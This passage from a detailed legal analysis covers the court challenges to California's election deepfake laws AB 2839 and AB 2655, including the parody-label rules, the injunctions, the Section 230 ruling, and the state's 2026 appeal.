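Both sides struggled over whether the Harris video looked authentic. In September 2024, California's Attorney General argued that a voter who saw Musk's repost, which did not mention parody, could have thought the video was real. By March 2025, the state was emphasising that parody generally fell outside the law. The challengers needed the law to cover the video, but they also argued that an average viewer would recognise a joke when "Harris" called Biden "the ultimate deep state puppet".

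If the law covered the video, Kohls needed a label. He had put "PARODY" in the title and disclosed that sounds or visuals were edited, but these disclosures did not meet AB 2839's rules on the label's wording, duration and size. The size rule is especially awkward for a mock campaign advertisement with a slogan in large type, because the label is an eleven-word sentence.

Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute submitted a still from the video in which the required label filled the screen. They compared the requirement with a San Francisco rule that the Ninth Circuit had found unduly burdensome because its warning would take up 20% of an advertisement. The state's two main briefs defend the label's wording and its placement on the video, but not its size. Mendez found that the label would drown out Kohls's message.

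The robocall is a much better argument for regulation, and no one in the litigation defended it. Mendez cited it as a real example of a deepfake that had deceived voters. The challengers conceded that California could probably ban a fake call in the governor's voice about a changed voting site, if the state could show that voters had relied on the call.

Yet AB 2839 fits such calls poorly. The legislature cited the Biden call as an example in its findings, but the law has no provision on fakes that keep people from voting, like the one Stein described in June 2024. To win, a plaintiff would have to show likely harm to a candidate or to confidence in the election result. A plaintiff suing over the Biden call would probably have to rely on harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects", a phrase that Mendez found too vague.

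He therefore objected to the law, not to punishing the caller. A ban on false information about voting procedures would cover a fake about a polling place more directly and would not affect Kohls. The challengers cited such laws in Hawaii and Virginia, though they did not concede that a law of this kind would necessarily be constitutional. Punishing a call that simply urges people not to vote, as the New Hampshire one did, might require a separate provision on impersonation or voter suppression.

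### What the final order blocks

The state asked Mendez to remove the size rule and keep the rest of the parody exemption. He refused, reasoning that the remaining rule would require labels on satire but not on more harmful media made to deceive. That reasoning holds only if the ban itself is invalid, because a valid ban would prohibit the harmful media outright. He also struck down the audio-only rule that he had spared in October, so he upheld no part of AB 2839. Because the audio-only rule belonged to the provisions for candidates who portray themselves, he now considered it discrimination by speaker.

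The permanent injunction is narrower than the court's reasoning. It bars Bonta, Weber and people acting with them from enforcing AB 2839 "against the named Plaintiffs", who are Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. The challengers had asked for an order protecting everyone. Mendez did not explain the limit, but two months earlier the Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need.

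The injunction does not protect other satirists, and it does not expressly bind the private candidates and viewers whom AB 2839 allows to sue. Anyone they sued would have to raise the constitutional defence again, and could cite Mendez's opinion as persuasive authority.

### The wider argument

Other courts' decisions give the ruling considerable support. The challengers cited federal appeals courts that had struck down laws against false campaign statements in Minnesota, Ohio and North Carolina, and state high courts that had done the same in Massachusetts and Washington. These courts worried that officials and political rivals would use such laws against their critics.

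Before the rulings, legal scholars had raised similar concerns about such laws. Richard Hasen, in a 2013 article that the challengers quoted, warned that bans on "deceptive" or "misleading" election speech could chill legitimate speech because the terms are so elastic. Eugene Volokh, in a 2024 article that Mendez cited, argued that lies about government officials and in election campaigns should be categorically immune from liability. Volokh thought a narrower restriction on lies about election procedures might pose fewer problems, a distinction that closely matches the alternative Mendez proposed.

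The best argument for a law like AB 2839 is that a convincing fake released the night before an election may leave no time to expose it. In October, Mendez quoted a passage from *Whitney v. California* (1927), under which the remedy for a falsehood is more speech, not enforced silence, "if there be time" to expose it. The state made a version of the timing argument, saying that voters might not learn the truth before casting their ballots. This argument supports a ban covering the last days of a campaign much better than one lasting 120 days.

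The state also pointed out that a federal appeals court had upheld a narrower ban on false statements by judicial candidates in *Winter v. Wolnitzek* (2016), and that the Supreme Court had upheld limits on campaigning near polling places. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the state, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness. But the center conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly", and Mendez quoted the concession in his ruling.

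## The ruling against AB 2655 and the appeal

Judge Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment, but he decided the challenge to AB 2655 on Section 230 alone. X Corp. and Rumble, the two platforms among the plaintiffs, won that ruling, and California then appealed.

### How Section 230 works

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 2655, two trial courts suggested in the 1990s that an online service could be liable for its users' defamatory posts if it moderated any content. That gave services a reason not to moderate. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which lets a service remove posts or leave them up without becoming legally responsible for what its users write.

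Under the main provision, subsection (c)(1), no one may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else has provided. Subsection (e)(3) applies this to the states: "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under an inconsistent state law. The Ninth Circuit's test comes from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) and *Calise v. Meta* (2024). Section 230 blocks a state-law claim if:

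1. the defendant provides an "interactive computer service", which covers almost any website or app with many users;
2. the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker;
3. the information comes from someone else.

Most disputes are about whether a claim treats the service as a publisher. To decide, the court asks where the legal duty comes from and what it requires. Yahoo could be liable for breaking a promise to take down fake profiles, and Snap for designing its app negligently, because neither duty came from publishing. But a claim fails if the company could have avoided liability only by removing or monitoring users' posts, whether or not the posts were true.

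Section 230 protects the service that hosts a post, not the person who wrote it, so it played no part in Kohls's challenge to AB 2839.

### Warnings in the legislature

The first version of AB 2655, dated 14 February 2024, stated that it did not alter online services' immunity under Section 230. Legislators deleted that clause in March, according to the *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), which Alliance Defending Freedom filed for Rumble, The Babylon Bee, Rickert and Kohls. The brief also cites an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis that recognised the risk of preemption. In July 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee said a challenge under Section 230 was likely.

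Supporters replied that the bill did not allow damages, so a platform risked little more than a court order. The Senate committee noted that the California Supreme Court had applied Section 230 to such orders in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), but considered the question far from settled nationally. Berman agreed to remove attorney's fees from the bill, along with a provision that would have required platforms to host candidates' labelled fakes of themselves. The committee thought these changes would help protect the bill but still expected a challenge.

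In a written argument that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, CITED said the bill "avoids concerns based on Section 230" because it covered only "provably false" content and did not require platforms to judge controversial opinions. This is a First Amendment argument and does not resolve the Section 230 objection. Congress passed Section 230 because of defamatory posts, which are also false.

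CITED also said that the European Union's Digital Services Act already imposed similar requirements on the same companies. If so, the companies could probably comply with AB 2655, but that does not show that California had the power to require it.

These were CITED's words, not Stein's. On KQED, Stein had acknowledged the Section 230 limit, but he did not mention it again in the September article with Berman.

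### The platforms' claims and the agreed stays

X Corp.'s *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) challenged AB 2655 under Section 230 and on several constitutional grounds. X argued that the law was a prior restraint because it suppressed speech before a court had finally decided that the speech was unprotected. X also argued that the law was vague and overrode X's editorial choices, which the Supreme Court had treated as protected speech in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

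X's main practical complaint was that the law pushed platforms to remove posts. Officials and candidates could sue a platform for leaving a post up, but the law gave no one a claim for a wrongful removal, so removing the post was the safe choice in a close case. The law's knowledge requirement gave platforms some protection, but a platform might have to go to court to use it.

Rumble made similar claims. It does not label users' posts because it does not want to express a view on them, and it objected to California forcing it to do so. Its staff review videos by eye, while users upload about 12,000 hours of new material a day. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) puts X's volume at roughly 170 billion posts a year, with 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024. Those reports covered every kind of complaint worldwide, so they give little indication of how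 many California election deepfakes X would have had to judge.

X also gave examples of posts that its reviewers might struggle to classify:

- A Republican National Committee video used AI-generated images to imagine a second Biden term, and its caption disclosed the use of AI.
- A user posted AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump's arrest.
- An account called Kamala HQ posted a clip of JD Vance saying that "sometimes the shoe fits" when Democrats call Republicans anti-union. The clip ended just before he exempted himself and Trump.

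The law probably did not cover the Vance clip, since he did say those words. The arrest pictures are harder to judge, because they could have fooled people and were not obviously satire.

AB 2655 exempted satire without requiring a label, so Kohls's labelled parody should have been exempt. But on the day of the signing, Newsom wrote of the parody that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal". He may have meant AB 2839, but a cautious platform still had reason to doubt that officials would respect the exemption.

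None of these questions arose in practice, because the state never enforced the law. The docket reproduced by Pollard shows that Mendez approved the agreed stay in January 2025, the day after AB 2655 took effect. The stay covered the entire law until 28 June, and he later extended it to 25 October. The orders applied to Bonta and Weber but did not mention the candidates and local prosecutors who could also sue under AB 2655.

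### The ruling of 5 August 2025

Mendez announced his decision at the end of the arguments on AB 2655 and read his reasons into the record. He called two parts of the test "pretty straightforward" because X and Rumble were online services and the posts came from their users. He then considered whether each of the law's three duties treated the platforms as publishers.

Mendez held that the duty to remove posts treated platforms as publishers, because deciding what to take down is a basic publishing function. He held that the labelling duty did too, because adding a label is similar to editing a post and changes how it appears. The reporting duty failed because it existed to support the other two.

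He also held that the reporting duty conflicted with subsection (c)(2)(B), which protects a service from liability for giving people the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. A platform that built a reporting tool could still face a lawsuit if officials thought the tool was inadequate.

The court's Section 230 reasoning is most secure on removal, since AB 2655 allowed courts to order platforms to take down users' posts. Labels are slightly different because the required label was the platform's own statement, in words chosen by the state, rather than information from a user. But platforms had to add it only because of what a user had posted. Stein had thought labels raised no First Amendment problem, but the court rejected the labeling requirement under Section 230, as it did the removal requirement.

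The ruling on reporting is easier to question. Four days before the hearing, in *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit blocked claims that would have required Twitter to remove posts, but allowed a claim that Twitter had badly designed its system for reporting child sexual abuse material. A state law that required only a working complaints button might therefore survive. The text of (c)(2)(B) also protects a service for "any action taken" to provide such tools, which is hard to apply to a platform that provides none. Still, a complaints button without a duty to act on complaints would have achieved little of what CITED wanted.

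Mendez said that "no parts of AB 2655 can be salvaged from Section 230's broad preemption framework," according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

In explaining why the platforms needed an injunction, Mendez accepted that compliance would be "nearly impossible", partly because at least 866 people would count as candidates in 2026. That figure appears too high, because X's breakdown includes 57 county clerks and 482 city clerks, whose offices fall outside the law's definition of a candidate. Without them, the total is about 330. The clerks would still count as elections officials, however, and Mendez also noted that the law did not define "elected official". The Section 230 ruling did not depend on the number of candidates.

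### The judgment and what it left undecided

A written judgment followed on 20 August. It permanently barred the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X Corp. and Rumble but did not decide their constitutional claims. The reasons are in the hearing transcript.

Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert had also challenged AB 2655, but they are not platforms and had made no claim under Section 230. On 28 August Mendez approved a settlement of their challenge to the law. The state agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any provider of an interactive computer service, and the three plaintiffs agreed that Mendez did not need to rule on their constitutional claims. The agreement ends if the Ninth Circuit vacates the Section 230 judgment.

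The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, writes on its case page that the court "did not address" AB 2655 because the state had agreed not to enforce it, but later describes an appeal from a ruling on that law. The first statement is true only of the constitutional claims by Kohls and the other content creators.

The agreement also protects many more companies than the injunction does. Meta, YouTube and TikTok did not sue, but the state promised not to enforce the law against them either.

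### The appeal

California filed its opening brief in the Ninth Circuit on 12 January 2026, and the plaintiffs answered on 11 March. The appeal concerns AB 2655, and the state accepts that the only issue under subsection (c)(1) is whether the law treats platforms as publishers. The answering briefs report no challenge to the ruling on AB 2839.

The state argues that being a publisher means making editorial choices, and that AB 2655 leaves platforms none. In a passage that X Corp. quotes, the state says a platform must remove or label a reported deepfake that meets the law's definition "regardless of the platform's own thoughts or preferences". X replies that platforms would still have to judge what counts as parody or as likely to harm a candidate, and that Section 230 forbids the state from taking away a publisher's choice. X's argument is stronger, because under the state's theory a law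 would be more likely to survive the more completely it dictated what a website could publish.

The state also says AB 2655 does not require platforms to monitor posts, only to respond to reports. That is mostly true, but after removing a deepfake, a platform must use "state-of-the-art techniques" to identify copies and remove those it finds. The plaintiffs add that a duty to remove posts is enough to trigger Section 230, whether or not the platform must search for them.

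The state's third argument is that platforms would be liable for disobeying a statute, not for a publishing decision. It relies on *A.B. v. Salesforce* (2024), in which a federal appeals court allowed sex-trafficking victims to sue a software company that had sold its tools to a website. But Salesforce's duty was to avoid knowingly profiting from trafficking, and it could have met that duty by refusing to do business with the site. A platform can comply with AB 2655 only by acting on users' posts. The Ninth Circuit has also applied Section 230 to claims under other statutes, including California's Unfair Competition Law in *Calise*.

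The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, responds to another of the state's arguments, which distinguishes publishers from distributors. Traditionally, a bookseller was liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation. AB 2655 similarly requires action only if a platform has received a report and knows what the content is or is reckless about it. But in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 also protects services from distributor liability, and other courts have followed it. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned that reading in 2020, so the argument may have a better chance in the Supreme Court than in the Ninth Circuit.

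Rumble, the Bee, Rickert and Kohls also ask the court to uphold the judgment on First Amendment grounds, so a win for California on Section 230 would not be enough to save AB 2655. Alliance Defending Freedom cites an expert, Christopher Lucas, who found that the effects of deepfakes on beliefs and trust were small or statistically insignificant compared with those of false text. It also quotes the state's expert, Alvarez, as saying that the effects on confidence in elections are "understudied". Under strict scrutiny the state has the burden of proof, so limited research weakens its case, even though it does not show that deepfakes are harmless.

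Eleven friend-of-the-court briefs support the challengers, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X. One is from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) and the First Amendment Coalition. Cahill does not list the briefs for the state, so it is unclear from its account whether CITED or California Common Cause filed one. Support for AB 2655 had been more limited in the district court, where EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) supported the state only on AB 2839.

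In August 2026 the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page listed no oral argument or decision.

### The rules for the 2026 campaign

California held its primary on 2 June 2026 and its general election on 3 November. AB 2655's removal periods for these elections would have begun on 2 February and 6 July. The table shows how the rulings affected the state's main rules on election deepfakes.

| Law | Main requirement | Effect of the litigation |
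|---|---|---|
| AB 2355 | Notice on political committees' AI-made or AI-altered advertisements | None, as no one challenged it in these cases |
| Section 20010 | The older, narrower ban on deceptive media of candidates | None, as no one challenged it in these cases |
| AB 2839 | The broader ban, with labels for realistic satire | The state cannot enforce it against Kohls, The Babylon Bee or Rickert |
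| AB 2655 | Large platforms must remove or label reported content | The state cannot enforce it against X or Rumble and has agreed not to enforce it against other online services |

A campaign committee that used AI to fake an opponent's speech in an advertisement therefore still had to disclose the use of AI, and the opponent might have been able to sue under section 20010. For an anonymous deepfake on social media, the main loss was AB 2655's 72-hour deadline, because a candidate may not be able to find the person who posted it.

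Platforms could still remove or label such posts under their own rules, and Section 230 protects them when they do. Kohls's Harris video was still on YouTube in March 2026 with a parody label and the notice "altered or synthetic content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.
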